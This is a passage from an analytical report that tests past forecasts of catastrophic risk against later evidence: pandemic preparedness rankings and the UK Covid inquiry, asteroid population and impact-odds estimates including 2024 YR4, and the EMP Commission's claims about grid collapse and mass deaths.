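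The 2016 model agrees less well with Marani and colleagues on the most severe epidemics. They estimated that one as intense as that of 1918 now comes about once in 400 years, while the model in effect allowed for one a century. Cutting that part of the model to a quarter would lower the $64 billion to about $37 billion. But a Covid-sized loss of $13.8 trillion every 120 years would by itself average about $115 billion a year. The commission's figure was too low because a moderately deadly pandemic proved far more expensive than expected.

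The chance of an extreme epidemic depends on how often new diseases emerge. The team noted that this rate had risen in the second half of the twentieth century, and calculated that tripling it would roughly triple the chance. Panel members had said for years that the risk was growing, without quantifying it.

### A plan for influenza

The international panels warned of more than one virus. The 2016 commission named coronaviruses, and the monitoring board wrote of a "respiratory pathogen" and asked governments to agree on sharing samples of pathogens other than influenza. National planners took a narrower view of the danger. The British case is the best documented, because a judge with power to compel evidence has examined it.

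*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Influenza had headed the government's official risk assessments since 2005. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered influenza alone, and officials virtually abandoned it when they first had to use it. They had assumed that the virus would spread whatever they did, so they had no system ready for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine.

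When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his briefing gave a 3 percent yearly chance of an influenza pandemic and a "reasonable worst case" of 750,000 deaths. Each figure is defensible, but the 3 percent covers all pandemics, including those far milder than the worst case. The three pandemics it is based on killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in Britain. A minister who multiplied the two figures would expect 22,500 deaths a year, whereas the historical average is about 2,700, or perhaps 4,000 after allowing for population growth. David Mathews had similarly confused the likely case with the worst case in 1976.

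Covid-19 killed about 226,000 people in Britain by the official count, so the worst case was not too mild. The serious error was in a different entry of Britain's public National Risk Register of 2017, which treated a new infectious disease as a smaller danger, with several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths. That estimate was based on SARS, Ebola and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, none of which had become a pandemic. The Covid-19 death toll was more than 2,000 times the register's upper figure.

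Hallett thought the pandemic was foreseeable. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes her finding that it "was not a black swan event" and that leaving it out was "a fundamental error". She had decent evidence, since SARS and MERS had both passed between people and a coronavirus may also have caused the 1889 pandemic. An expert witness, Jimmy Whitworth, called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020, but he said so in 2023, after it had happened. He and a colleague also told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agreed.

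Expecting influenza was reasonable, since it was, and remains, the most likely single cause of the next pandemic. The fairest criticism is therefore that officials planned for only one version of it and drew up no scenario in which the disease spread before symptoms appeared or in which containment might work. Hallett blamed groupthink among the advisers and ministers who did not challenge them. She recommended that planners stop relying on reasonable worst cases and assess a range of scenarios, with outside "red teams" to challenge their assumptions.

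### The countries thought ready

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. They worked with the Economist Intelligence Unit to score 195 countries out of 100 on measures such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency plans. The average score was 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

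The United States and the United Kingdom, ranked first and second in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, went on to have some of the highest Covid-19 death rates among rich countries. New Zealand, ranked 35th, had almost no excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic. In 2020 Abbey and colleagues compared OECD countries' scores with their early Covid-19 results in *PLOS ONE* and concluded that the index did not predict them.

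Simple comparisons of this kind are biased against the index for two reasons. Countries with good laboratories and registries score highly and record a larger share of their Covid-19 deaths. They also tend to be richer and so have older populations, and the disease mostly killed older people. Either effect could make preparation look useless, or even harmful, when it had helped.

Two later studies tried to correct for this and reached different answers. In *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators studied infections and death rates in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for age and other factors. They found no meaningful link between these outcomes and the index or other measures of preparedness, but countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

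A 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues in *BMJ Global Health* used excess deaths instead of reported deaths. For each country, they calculated how many people would have died if its age groups had died at the rates of a reference country, then divided the actual excess deaths by that number. After adjusting for income, they found that countries that scored higher on the index had lower ratios. Some of the index's makers co-wrote the study, which is a reason to treat the result with care but not to dismiss it.

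More worryingly, the link vanished when the team used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead. Many poor countries have no complete death records, so modellers estimate the missing deaths from other facts about each country, some of which may be correlated with preparedness. A result that depends on the choice of model is weak support. The index probably measured something useful about poor countries without laboratories or disease surveillance. It was poor at predicting which rich countries would cope, because it measured the resources governments had and could not measure whether they would use them in time.

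The monitoring board's warning held up better than the index. In 2019 its members wrote that the world was not prepared and that the great majority of health systems could not handle a large influx of patients with a lethal respiratory infection. They made no exception for the countries ranked highest in the index.

### What the successors say

Pandemic warnings now include probabilities more often than they did. *Global health 2050* (2024), the report of a commission convened by *The Lancet*, drew on simulations by Madhav and colleagues, who borrowed the methods that insurers use for earthquakes and hurricanes. They modelled how a virus first passes from animals to people and then spreads, and simulated tens of thousands of possible pandemics. The commission put the chance of a pandemic that kills at least 25 million people in the next ten years at more than 20 percent. This forecast can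 be checked, and it is bold. It implies a chance of at least 2.2 percent a year, more than twice the rate for a Covid-sized epidemic implied by the work of Marani and colleagues when excess deaths are used.

Hallett was less exact. She wrote that another pandemic was a question of "when" and not "if", and that there was overwhelming evidence that one was likely "in the near to medium future". She gave no probability, date or minimum size, so her forecast can't be proved wrong. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry announced that all four UK governments had responded to her recommendations by January 2025.

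British officials had already dropped the assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza. The 2023 National Risk Register described an unmitigated respiratory pandemic caused by an unspecified virus, with half the population ill and up to 840,000 deaths, and gave it a 5 to 25 percent chance of occurring within five years. The old frequency of 3 percent a year, or about 14 percent over five years, falls near the middle of that range. But the old figure covers pandemics of every size, while the register's estimate is for a scenario with a toll more than three times Britain's in 1918.

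## Asteroid impact: checking early estimates against a census of the sky

The pandemic panels took their yearly odds from the three pandemics of the twentieth century. No object large enough to cause a global catastrophe has hit the Earth in recorded history, so astronomers counted the objects instead of the impacts. The Spaceguard panel's 1992 estimates depended on the number of objects, and astronomers have since found nearly all the large ones.

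### From a count of asteroids to deaths per year

Astronomers estimate how many near-Earth objects there are of each size and how often one should hit the Earth, use the energy of the impact to judge the damage, and then calculate the expected annual deaths.

Small objects far outnumber large ones. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) used the formula N = 1,148 × D^−2.354, where N is the number of objects wider than D kilometres. That gives 1,148 objects wider than 1 km but only about 225 wider than 2 km.

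The average near-Earth object has a chance of about 1.6 in a billion of hitting the Earth in any year, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a report to the US government. The council put the number of objects wider than 1 km at 940. Multiplying the two gives 1.5 in a million a year, or one impact in about 660,000 years, which the council rounded to 700,000. Its table of sizes, energies and intervals shows how steeply the danger changes with size:

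| Diameter | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Average interval | Scale of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 1 | 200 years | Explosion in the air |
| 50 m | 10 | 2,000 years | Local |
| 140 m | 300 | 30,000 years | Regional |
| 1 km | 100,000 | 700,000 years | Possibly global |
| 10 km | 100 million | 100 million years | Mass extinction |

Most small impacts kill nobody, because they happen over oceans or empty land. But an asteroid a kilometre or two wide would throw enough fine dust into the stratosphere to dim the Sun and ruin harvests around the world, so people would starve thousands of kilometres from the crater.

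### The Spaceguard estimate

The first estimates of this danger were very rough. At a 1981 workshop, some participants estimated the chance of an impact destroying civilisation at 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Chapman and Morrison's *Risk to Civilization*. They thought it could be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million, a range of more than three thousandfold.

David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, chaired the Spaceguard panel that met in 1991. Its chapter *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* set the threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid "perhaps near 2 km" wide and assumed one such impact every 500,000 years, killing a quarter of humanity. The rest is multiplication:

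- 1/500,000 a year × 1/4 killed = a 1 in 2 million chance of death a year for each person;
- 1 in 2 million × 5 billion people = 2,500 expected deaths a year.

The panel made the same calculation for explosions like the one that flattened 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest near the Tunguska river in 1908. It assumed one every 300 years, each devastating 5,000 square kilometres, and got 150 expected deaths a year. (The chapter gives that area as a ten-thousandth of the Earth's surface, but it is nearer a hundred-thousandth, the share that produces the panel's answer.) Large impacts therefore made up about 94 percent of the estimated risk.

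In 1994 Morrison and the planetary scientist Clark Chapman published the comparison that made the subject famous, between the risks of dying in an impact and in a plane crash. A yearly risk of 1 in 2 million adds up to about 1 in 29,000 over a 70-year life. Their table in *Nature*, as reprinted in The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)*, gives 1 in 40,000 for an impact and 1 in 20,000 for a passenger aircraft crash. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball wrote in the Independent that the two chances were equal, which is close enough given the uncertainties.

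The comparison between the risks of dying in an air crash and in an asteroid impact is arithmetically sound, but the deaths are spread differently over time. Air crashes kill some people in most years, and the figure for them comes from counting those deaths. The impact figure averages the deaths from one enormous disaster over hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nobody dies.

NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* acknowledged that catastrophic impacts might be twice as frequent as it had assumed, or only a tenth as frequent. To find out, it proposed six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. They would find more than 90 percent of the threatening asteroids wider than 1 km within two decades, a task that would have taken over a century at the existing rate of discovery.

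### The count falls by half

Astronomers have not found every asteroid, so they estimate the total indirectly. One method uses repeat sightings. If half the asteroids that a telescope detects in a year are already in the catalogue, then roughly half of all such asteroids have been found. This tends to underestimate the total, because the easiest asteroids to see enter the catalogue first. Astronomers also simulate a survey to estimate what fraction of asteroids it should have found, or infer the total from craters on the Moon.

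An asteroid's size is also hard to estimate, because an ordinary telescope measures brightness. A dark asteroid 2 km wide can look as bright as a pale one 1 km wide.

The panel's chapter *The Near-Earth-Object Population* estimated that there were 2,100 asteroids wider than 1 km, with an uncertainty of a factor of two. In January 2000, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced that David Rabinowitz of Yale and colleagues, using an automated camera on a telescope in Hawaii, had cut the prevailing estimate from between 1,000 and 2,000 to between 500 and 1,000.

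Rabinowitz probably lowered the estimate too much. Morrison, Harris and colleagues (2003), in *Dealing with the Impact Hazard*, pointed out that his figure was based on only about 100 asteroids and that its central value, near 700, was hard to reconcile with the pace of new discoveries. They preferred 1,000, give or take 200. Stuart and Binzel (2004), in *Bias-corrected population, size distribution, and impact hazard for the near-Earth objects*, corrected for the dark asteroids that surveys miss and estimated 1,090.

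The best check came from an infrared space telescope, which measures an asteroid's heat and so gives a better idea of its size. In 2011 its team estimated that there were 981 near-Earth asteroids larger than one kilometer. Astronomers had found 911 of them, or 93 percent, which met the Spaceguard goal of 90 percent, the magazine Astronomy reported.

| Year | Who made the estimate | Asteroids wider than about 1 km | Already found |
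|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Spaceguard panel | 2,100 (1,050–4,200) | About 7% |
| 2000 | Rabinowitz and colleagues | 500–1,000 | 322 |
| 2003 | NASA | About 1,100 | 645 |
| 2004 | Stuart and Binzel | 1,090 ± 180 | 56% |
| 2010 | National Research Council | 940 | Nearly 85% |
| 2011 | Infrared survey team | 981 | 911 |

Alan Harris, who had published many of these estimates and supplied the council's, later discovered a rounding error in his own estimates. Correcting it cut the estimated number of large asteroids still to be found from more than 100 to fewer than 40, according to Zimmerman's *Astronomers reduce estimate of still undiscovered dangerous asteroids*. Astronomers who pooled nine surveys have since estimated the total number of large asteroids at about 920, plus or minus 10.

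The panel's estimate of 2,100 asteroids was a little over twice the true number, just outside the panel's own range. The actual error was slightly larger, because the panel counted only asteroids that can reach the Earth's orbit, and the later figures include some that cannot.

The panel's impact rate was further off. NASA's 2003 formula gives about 225 objects wider than 2 km, which implies one impact that large about every 2.8 million years instead of every 500,000. That makes such impacts more than five times rarer than the panel estimated, but the difference is within the tenfold margin it had stated. At the lower rate, and still assuming that a quarter of humanity would die, a person's lifetime risk of dying in such an impact falls from 1 in 29,000 to about 1 in 160,000, an eighth of the risk from air crashes in the Planetary Society's table.

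The panel also overestimated the danger from comets, attributing about a quarter of the hazard to them. NASA's 2003 study put their share at about 1 percent, partly because only two long-period comets passed within 15 million km of the Earth between 1900 and 2002, compared with 155 near-Earth asteroids.

The smaller population also made the search easier, and Morrison and colleagues credited the lower count with bringing the 90 percent goal within reach. Nobody built the six large telescopes as the panel had designed them, and surveys reached the goal mostly with mirrors about 1 metre wide. The panel was right that a search was affordable but overestimated how much equipment it needed.

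The severity claim has not been tested in this way. The death of a quarter of humanity and the 2 km threshold were both assumptions. Morrison and colleagues reported a challenge to estimates of how much fine dust an impact makes that could put the threshold anywhere from 1 to 4 km. By the 2003 formula, objects wider than 1 km hit 26 times as often as objects wider than 4 km. Uncertainty about the effects of an impact now matters far more than uncertainty about the number of asteroids.

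### How finding asteroids lowers the risk

Finding an asteroid changes what astronomers know, but not whether it will hit the Earth this century. Before they find it, they have to assign it the average chance of impact for its size. Once they know from its orbit that it will miss, its share of the estimated risk drops to zero. The remaining risk comes from objects nobody has found. The National Research Council compared the search to looking both ways before crossing a street, which has no effect on the traffic.

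The council put expected deaths at more than 1,000 a year before the survey began and 91 a year once it was 85 percent complete. The estimate fell by more than 85 percent because the biggest asteroids are the brightest, so the surveys found them first. Large asteroids not yet found accounted for about half of the 91 expected deaths, and smaller ones for the rest.

The 1992 panel had promised to reduce the risk by up to 75 percent in 25 years, and the survey achieved a larger reduction in less time. The panel probably set its figure at 75 percent because it believed the other quarter of the risk came from comets, which no survey can catalogue in advance.

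Some of the falls in the published figures came from revised estimates rather than asteroid discoveries. In 2003 NASA's team expected about 300 casualties a year to remain in 2008, after the survey was 90 percent complete. About 53 percent of that came from tsunamis, 30 percent from global effects and 17 percent from smaller impacts on land. The council's figure of 91 assumed a slightly less complete survey, so discoveries cannot explain why it was so much lower. The council used newer estimates with fewer middle-sized asteroids and less deadly tsunamis, though it warned that the tsunami revision "may not be warranted".

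NASA's 2003 team recommended a further survey of asteroids down to 140 metres wide, which would cut its estimate of 300 casualties a year to fewer than 30. Stokes (2017), in *Update to determine the feasibility of enhancing the search and characterization*, recommended a survey with the same aim of removing 90 percent of the risk from objects under a kilometre wide, but expected up to 80 casualties a year to remain. This suggests that the estimated risk from small objects had grown since 2003.

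The objection that prevention lowered the risk does not apply to asteroids, because nobody has deflected one that was going to hit the Earth. The survey's observations lowered the estimate. If the survey had found an asteroid on course for a collision, the estimate would have risen, and engineers might have been able to deflect it. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) notes that NASA's DART spacecraft struck a 150-metre asteroid moon and shortened its orbit by 33 minutes.

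None of the large asteroids found so far threatens the Earth within the next century. That doesn't show that the panel's impact rate was too high, because even at one impact in 500,000 years the chance of one in a given century is only 1 in 5,000. The lower rate is based on the asteroid count and orbital mechanics, and it has some independent support from geology. Stuart and Binzel calculated how many craters the asteroid population they estimated should have made on the Earth and the Moon, and the result matched the actual number.

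### Chelyabinsk and the smaller asteroids

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide entered the atmosphere at 19 km a second and exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of about 500 kilotons of TNT. The explosion injured more than 1,000 people, mostly with broken glass, and killed nobody. According to the council's table, an object of roughly that size should arrive about once every 200 years.

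Peter Brown, a physicist at the University of Western Ontario, and colleagues then examined almost 20 years of large fireballs recorded by US government sensors. With Chelyabinsk included, objects tens of metres wide seemed to arrive about five times as often as the smaller fireballs implied. The team suggested there might be ten times as many objects this size as other methods had indicated.

One objection to the new analysis is that it depended on a single event. If such explosions happen once in 200 years, the chance of at least one in 20 years is about 10 percent, and if they happen five times as often it is about 40 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, which is weak evidence. It is weaker still because the explosion prompted the new analysis, and a rate calculated just after a rare event tends to be too high. Brown accepted the main point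 in *Updated Population and Risk Assessment for Airbursts from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* (Boslough, Brown and Harris, 2015), which agreed that a single event was not statistically significant by itself.

Harris used better telescope evidence to raise the estimated number of 20-metre asteroids by a factor of 2.6 and double that of 40-metre ones. The authors concluded that this resolved most of the disagreement between the telescope and fireball data.

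In *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025), Chow and Brown again found a significant gap between the fireball and telescope rates for objects about 10 metres wide, and found no sign that the recent break-up of asteroids passing close to the Earth could explain it. In *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026), Cheng and Scolnic converted four sets of Earth records to a common scale. The resulting rates for impacts by objects wider than 10 metres ranged from one every 2 years to one every 13 years, between 2.2 and 21 times the rates in their models.

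Cheng and Scolnic found similar mismatches for the Moon, Mars and Jupiter, but the lunar records disagreed with one another by a factor of 100, so converting a flash or a crater into an asteroid's size adds large errors. Adding comets from the region of Jupiter to the models narrowed the gap for the Earth. Telescope and fireball records both support an increase of two or three times over the older estimates, but only some of the fireball records support a tenfold increase.

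Researchers also disagreed about damage. Brown's team found that the usual method, which treats the blast like a nuclear explosion of the same energy, overestimated the damage at Chelyabinsk. Mark Boslough's simulations at Sandia National Laboratories had suggested that the method underestimates damage, because an exploding asteroid keeps moving and carries its energy towards the ground. The angle of entry may explain the difference. The Chelyabinsk asteroid came in at 18 degrees from the horizontal, which spread its energy high in the air. About 90 percent of impacts are steeper. Boslough and colleagues acknowledged that they had not run enough simulations to say when each result holds.

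In 1992 this dispute would hardly have affected the total expected deaths, since small impacts made up only 6 percent of them. Now that astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids, small ones account for much of the remaining risk.

### Why the odds climb and then collapse

Astronomers also estimate the probability that an individual asteroid will hit the Earth on a given date. A few nights of observations fit many slightly different orbits, each of which puts the asteroid in a different place on the day of its closest approach. The impact probability is the share of those places that the Earth covers. More observations shrink the region of possible places. While the Earth is still inside the region, it covers a growing share of it and the odds rise. Usually the region eventually shrinks until it no longer includes the Earth, and the odds fall to zero.

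In December 2004, the estimated odds that Apophis, an asteroid almost 300 metres wide, would hit Earth in 2029 rose to about 2.7 percent within days. Further observations then ruled out an impact that year.

Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide, in the last days of 2024. It became the most serious impact threat in almost two decades, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). The odds of its hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 peaked at 3.1 percent. Observers soon ruled out that impact, but the asteroid could still hit the Moon, and *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) gives the odds of that as 4.3 percent.

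The orbit figures in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) are detailed enough to check the odds of a lunar impact. On the coordinate with the most uncertainty, the 2025 orbit put the asteroid 269,000 km from the Earth, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. A lunar impact required a value between 257,870 and 260,500 km, which has a probability of 4.2 percent under a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. If new observations had halved the standard deviation without moving the mean, the odds would have risen to 6.3 percent.

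In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. The new value was 280,610 ± 720 km, 28 standard deviations from the nearest lunar impact. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, and de Wit and colleagues also ruled out any impact with the Earth over the next 100 years. In *2024 YR4*, Deen and Lam (2026) had already found what may be the same asteroid in survey images from 2016. Those images give a distance of 22,001 km, consistent with the Webb result.

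Neither collapse in the odds means that the earlier estimate was wrong. If the odds are calibrated, about 31 of every 32 asteroids that reach a 1 in 32 chance of impact will miss. A rise before the collapse is also normal. Among asteroids given a 1 percent chance, up to a third should reach 3 percent, since the average is still 1 percent if the rest fall to zero. A collapse was 97 percent likely if YR4's odds were right and certain if there was never any danger, so it is only slight evidence for the latter.

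### What would show that the odds are calibrated

The standard test of calibration compares the number of events with the sum of the forecast probabilities. The two should match, with a variance equal to the sum of p(1 − p), so 100 alerts at 3 percent should produce about three impacts, with a standard deviation of 1.7. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) applies the test to a related question, whether a newly spotted object is a near-Earth object.

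At a rate of two such alerts in 20 years, collecting 100 would take 1,000 years. The long lists of less threatening asteroids can't make up for this shortage. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (2021) counted 1,214 asteroids with some chance of hitting the Earth by 2121, but most of the chances were so small that the expected number of impacts was close to zero.

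The background impact rate provides a rough check in the meantime. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) uses it to estimate what share of the asteroids on warning lists should turn out to be real impactors, assuming that surveys find every impactor in advance. If objects about 50 metres wide hit once in 2,000 years and one alert in 32 is real, alerts like YR4's should come about once in 60 years. Surveys still miss most asteroids of that size, so alerts are rarer, but they also look decades ahead, so some alerts come earlier. There has been one alert for an object this small since 2004, which is consistent with calibrated odds but also with odds that are somewhat wrong.

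Very small asteroids offer a faster test because they hit often. On 3 December 2024 an observatory in Arizona spotted 2024 XA1 about ten hours before it fell. *The fall of asteroid 2024 XA1 and the location of possible meteorites* (2025) reports that warning systems first gave it about a 1 percent chance of hitting, then raised this to 100 percent after follow-up observations by other telescopes. *Monitoring near-Earth-object discoveries for imminent impactors* (2018) reran the early observations of two earlier impactors and got probabilities of 92 and 80 percent. These results are encouraging, but researchers picked the two earlier cases because the asteroids had hit. A fair test would also include every asteroid that was given an 80 percent chance and missed, which would require warning centres to keep and publish all their early odds.

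*Completeness of Impact Monitoring* (2018) found that the European and American monitoring systems, which work independently, produced very similar lists of possible impacts. This agreement makes a programming error unlikely, but both systems rely on much the same observations, and neither would reveal a fault in those observations.

A better test, which requires no impacts, is to check the orbit uncertainties used to calculate the odds. Astronomers do this whenever they find an asteroid again. Webb found 2024 YR4 half a standard deviation from its predicted position, which is a good result but only one case. Across thousands of recovered asteroids, about 68% should be within one standard deviation of their predicted position on any single coordinate. If many more fell outside, the stated uncertainties would be too small and the impact odds calculated from them would be wrong.

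## Electromagnetic pulse: checking severity claims with laboratory tests and grid models

Astronomers could test the Spaceguard panel's figures by counting asteroids, but no country has ever suffered a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack, so there are no attacks to count. The EMP Commission also gave no probability for one. Its severity claims are easier to test. They depend on a chain of events in which the pulse breaks equipment, the broken equipment blacks out the country, the blackout lasts for months, and people die for lack of food, water and medicine. Engineers have tested the first step on real equipment and modelled the middle steps, but very little evidence supports the last one.

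### How the pulse reaches the grid

When a nuclear weapon explodes between about 40 and 400 km up, its gamma rays strike the atmosphere and produce a radio pulse that reaches everything within line of sight. The pulse has three parts. The fast part, E1, peaks within a few billionths of a second. Power lines and cables pick it up like aerials and carry the surge into connected equipment, including protective relays, which detect faults on a line and signal circuit breakers to disconnect it. The middle part, E2, resembles lightning, which grids can already withstand. The slow part, E3, can last for several minutes.

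In the slow part of the pulse, the more damaging component is known as the heave. Debris from the bomb streams down the Earth's magnetic field lines and heats a patch of the upper atmosphere, which rises. As the charged particles in this patch move up through the magnetic field, they create electric currents overhead, which induce an electric field in the ground. The field is a few tens of volts per kilometre, but the voltage adds up along a transmission line. A field of 35 volts per kilometre produces 7,000 volts along a 200 km line.

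That voltage pushes a nearly steady current through transformers designed for alternating current. The current saturates a transformer's iron core during part of every cycle, which makes the transformer overheat and draw much more of the power that a grid needs to hold its voltage up. If many transformers do this at once, the voltage of a whole region can collapse. Solar storms harm grids in the same way, though the American standard for storms assumes a field of only 8 volts per kilometre.

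William Graham, the commission's chair, explained why the order of the pulse's parts matters at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008, printed as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). In August 2003 a sagging power line touched a tree, and about an hour later most of the north-eastern United States had no electricity. The protective equipment worked, so nothing broke, and the power was back within two days. Graham said a pulse would damage the protective equipment itself, which could then fail to save the large transformers. Much of the later technical dispute is about whether this would happen.

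The only direct experience comes from nuclear tests in 1962. An American bomb that exploded about 400 km above the Pacific put out street lights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telecommunications relay in Hawaii, 1,400 km away. Soviet bombs over Central Asia damaged overhead and buried cables 600 km away and blew fuses. The equipment of 1962 had almost none of the microelectronics that now control power grids, so the tests are a poor guide to what would fail today.

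### What the commission claimed

In 2004 the EMP Commission wrote that the damage from an electromagnetic pulse "could be sufficient to be catastrophic to the Nation", and that failures might reinforce one another until they had "irreversible effects on the country's ability to support its population". Its *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) added that a single attack might shut down a large part of the grid in the exposed area almost instantly. Some essential parts were no longer made in the United States and normally took up to a year to obtain.

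The EMP Commission's 2017 claims were more specific and more severe. It wrote that a nationwide blackout "could plausibly last a year or longer" and that a long one could kill "a large fraction of the American people". In their summary, the commissioners wrote that an attack could threaten the survival of a majority of the population. The footnote to the year-long blackout cites a study of damage to satellites, although the claim is about transformers and power lines.

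All these claims use "could" or "may", which suits a commission that "did not attempt to establish the relative likelihood" of a strike. According to the 2004 report's appendix on method, the commissioners considered only "the most strategically significant cases", in which one or a few warheads could cause widespread and possibly long-lasting disruption. They left out weak or badly placed bursts, so their severity claims describe something close to a worst case. This was a reasonable way to answer Congress's question about what an enemy could do, but few readers of the main text would have known that the commissioners chose the cases for their severity.

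They were also short of data. According to the appendix, few people had tested modern electronics against a pulse, so the commission paid for some "illustrative testing" of its own. Graham told the House committee that the commission had neither the money nor the staff for comprehensive tests.

### Nine out of ten Americans

The best-known claim about EMP, that an attack would kill 90 percent of Americans within a year, can be traced to an exchange at the July 2008 hearing. Roscoe Bartlett, the congressman who had done most to get the commission created, told the committee that he had read *One Second After*, a then-unpublished novel by William Forstchen. In it, an enemy launches a missile from a ship and explodes a warhead 300 miles above Nebraska. A year later, 90 percent of the population is dead, and 25,000 people are left alive in New York City. Bartlett asked Graham whether this realistically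 showed what "a really robust EMP laydown" (a very strong attack) could do.

Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He said that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people, most of whom do not produce their own food. Ten percent of the population would be 30 million, he said, and that was "probably the range where we could survive as a basically rural economy".

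Graham therefore reasoned by analogy that because the United States had about 31 million people in 1860, it could support roughly that many without electricity. The 2017 report makes a similar comparison but uses a population of "less than 60 million" in the 1800s. If 60 million of today's Americans could survive, the death toll would be about 80 percent instead of 90, with twice as many survivors. The analogy is too loose to support either figure. A modern collapse might be worse because Americans in 1860 had horses and knew how to farm with them, or milder because modern Americans have better seed, stocks of grain and fuel, and neighbours who could send food. Both estimates also assume that the whole country loses power for a year, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

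Accounts of the estimate soon dropped its conditions. The Washington Examiner's *New EMP warning* quoted a report by Peter Pry, the commission's chief of staff, in which "Nine of 10 Americans are dead from starvation, disease, and societal collapse". According to the newspaper, Pry thought a primitive nuclear weapon would be enough, whereas Bartlett had asked about a very strong attack. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* reprinted Graham's answer from 2008. The figure came from a novelist, Bartlett asked Graham about it, and people eventually attributed Graham's guess to the commission as a finding, although nobody involved had published a calculation.

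Randy Horton, who ran the electricity industry's research on EMP, told Utility Dive that anyone could find reports online predicting a blackout of many months and the deaths of nine out of ten Americans. "Our research and what we did didn't show that," he said. But his team had not studied deaths, so its work is relevant to the 90 percent estimate only because it casts doubt on the yearlong blackout behind that estimate.

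### How strong is the slow pulse?

The EMP Commission's main new physical evidence in 2017 was an estimate that the strongest heave field American grids might face is 85 volts per kilometre. *Recommended E3 HEMP Heave Electric Field Waveform for the Critical Infrastructures* (2017) bases the estimate on magnetic measurements from three ground stations during two of the 1962 tests. Soviet scientists had given the commission these measurements in the early 2000s. The commission's experts converted them into electric fields by assuming a ground conductivity that produces strong fields, though some kinds of ground would produce stronger ones. The highest field at any station was 16.6 volts per kilometre.

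None of the stations was at the spot where the field would have been strongest, so the experts scaled the results up. They started from the most distant station in the test at 300 km:

- 3.1 volts per kilometre at the station × 21.3 for its position = 66 volts per kilometre;
- 66 × 1.27, because the heave is stronger nearer the magnetic equator = 85 volts per kilometre in the southern United States.

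The experts wrote that measurements were the most believable evidence because computer models of the heave were still imperfect. Yet both multipliers come from a computer model, and together they multiply the measured value by 27. The same procedure gives 52 volts per kilometre for the other Soviet test, at 150 km, and the commission recommended the higher figure, 85. Its experts also said that 85 was not an absolute worst case, since a bigger bomb could produce somewhat more. The figure is a fair upper estimate, but it depends heavily on the model.

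*Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks* (Brouillette, 2021) set out the US government's own figures. In January 2021 Dan Brouillette, the energy secretary, recommended that owners of electrical equipment test it against a heave of up to 50 volts per kilometre, twice the 25 that his department then assessed as the threat. The doubling allowed for errors in the models and for changes over the 30 to 50 years that such equipment lasts. Brouillette wrote that the benchmarks were not standards for protecting equipment and did not describe the level of risk.

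| Estimate | Peak heave field (volts per kilometre) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value at a Soviet station, 1962 | 16.6 | Calculated from the measured magnetic field |
| Energy Department, current threat, 2021 | 25 | Government assessment |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 35 | Computer model |
| Energy Department, test benchmark, 2021 | 50 | Twice the assessed threat |
| Commission's method, 150 km test | 52 | Scaled up from one station |
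| Commission's recommendation, 2017 | 85 | Scaled up from one station |

The gap between the commission and the department is smaller than it looks because the department's figures are for 40 degrees north, which runs through the middle of the country and has about the same magnetic latitude as the Soviet tests. At that latitude, the commission's figure drops from 85 to 66, which is 2.6 times the department's assessed threat. An uncertainty of that size is modest for this subject, but it would matter a great deal if the number of transformers lost depended mainly on the peak field.

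### The industry's tests

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit funded by electricity companies, began the largest civilian study of the question with 63 American utilities in April 2016 and published the results three years later (EPRI, 2019). According to Horton's *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (2019), the engineers assumed a one-megaton bomb exploding 200 km up. They considered two strengths of fast pulse, 25 and 50 kilovolts per metre, and used the Los Alamos field of 35 volts per kilometre for the heave. They calculated the heave's effects for 11 possible targets across the country.

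For the fast pulse, the engineers exposed relays to the radiated field in one laboratory and injected surges into their terminals in another. They then compared the voltages at which relays failed with the voltages that a model predicted substation cables would pick up. Relays withstood the radiated field better than the engineers had expected, but they failed at lower injected voltages, and the cables picked up more voltage than expected. Experts also predicted poorly in the Pentagon programme of the 1990s, where their pass-or-fail predictions did no better than chance. These errors are a good reason to trust tests over judgement, whether the judgement is alarming or reassuring.

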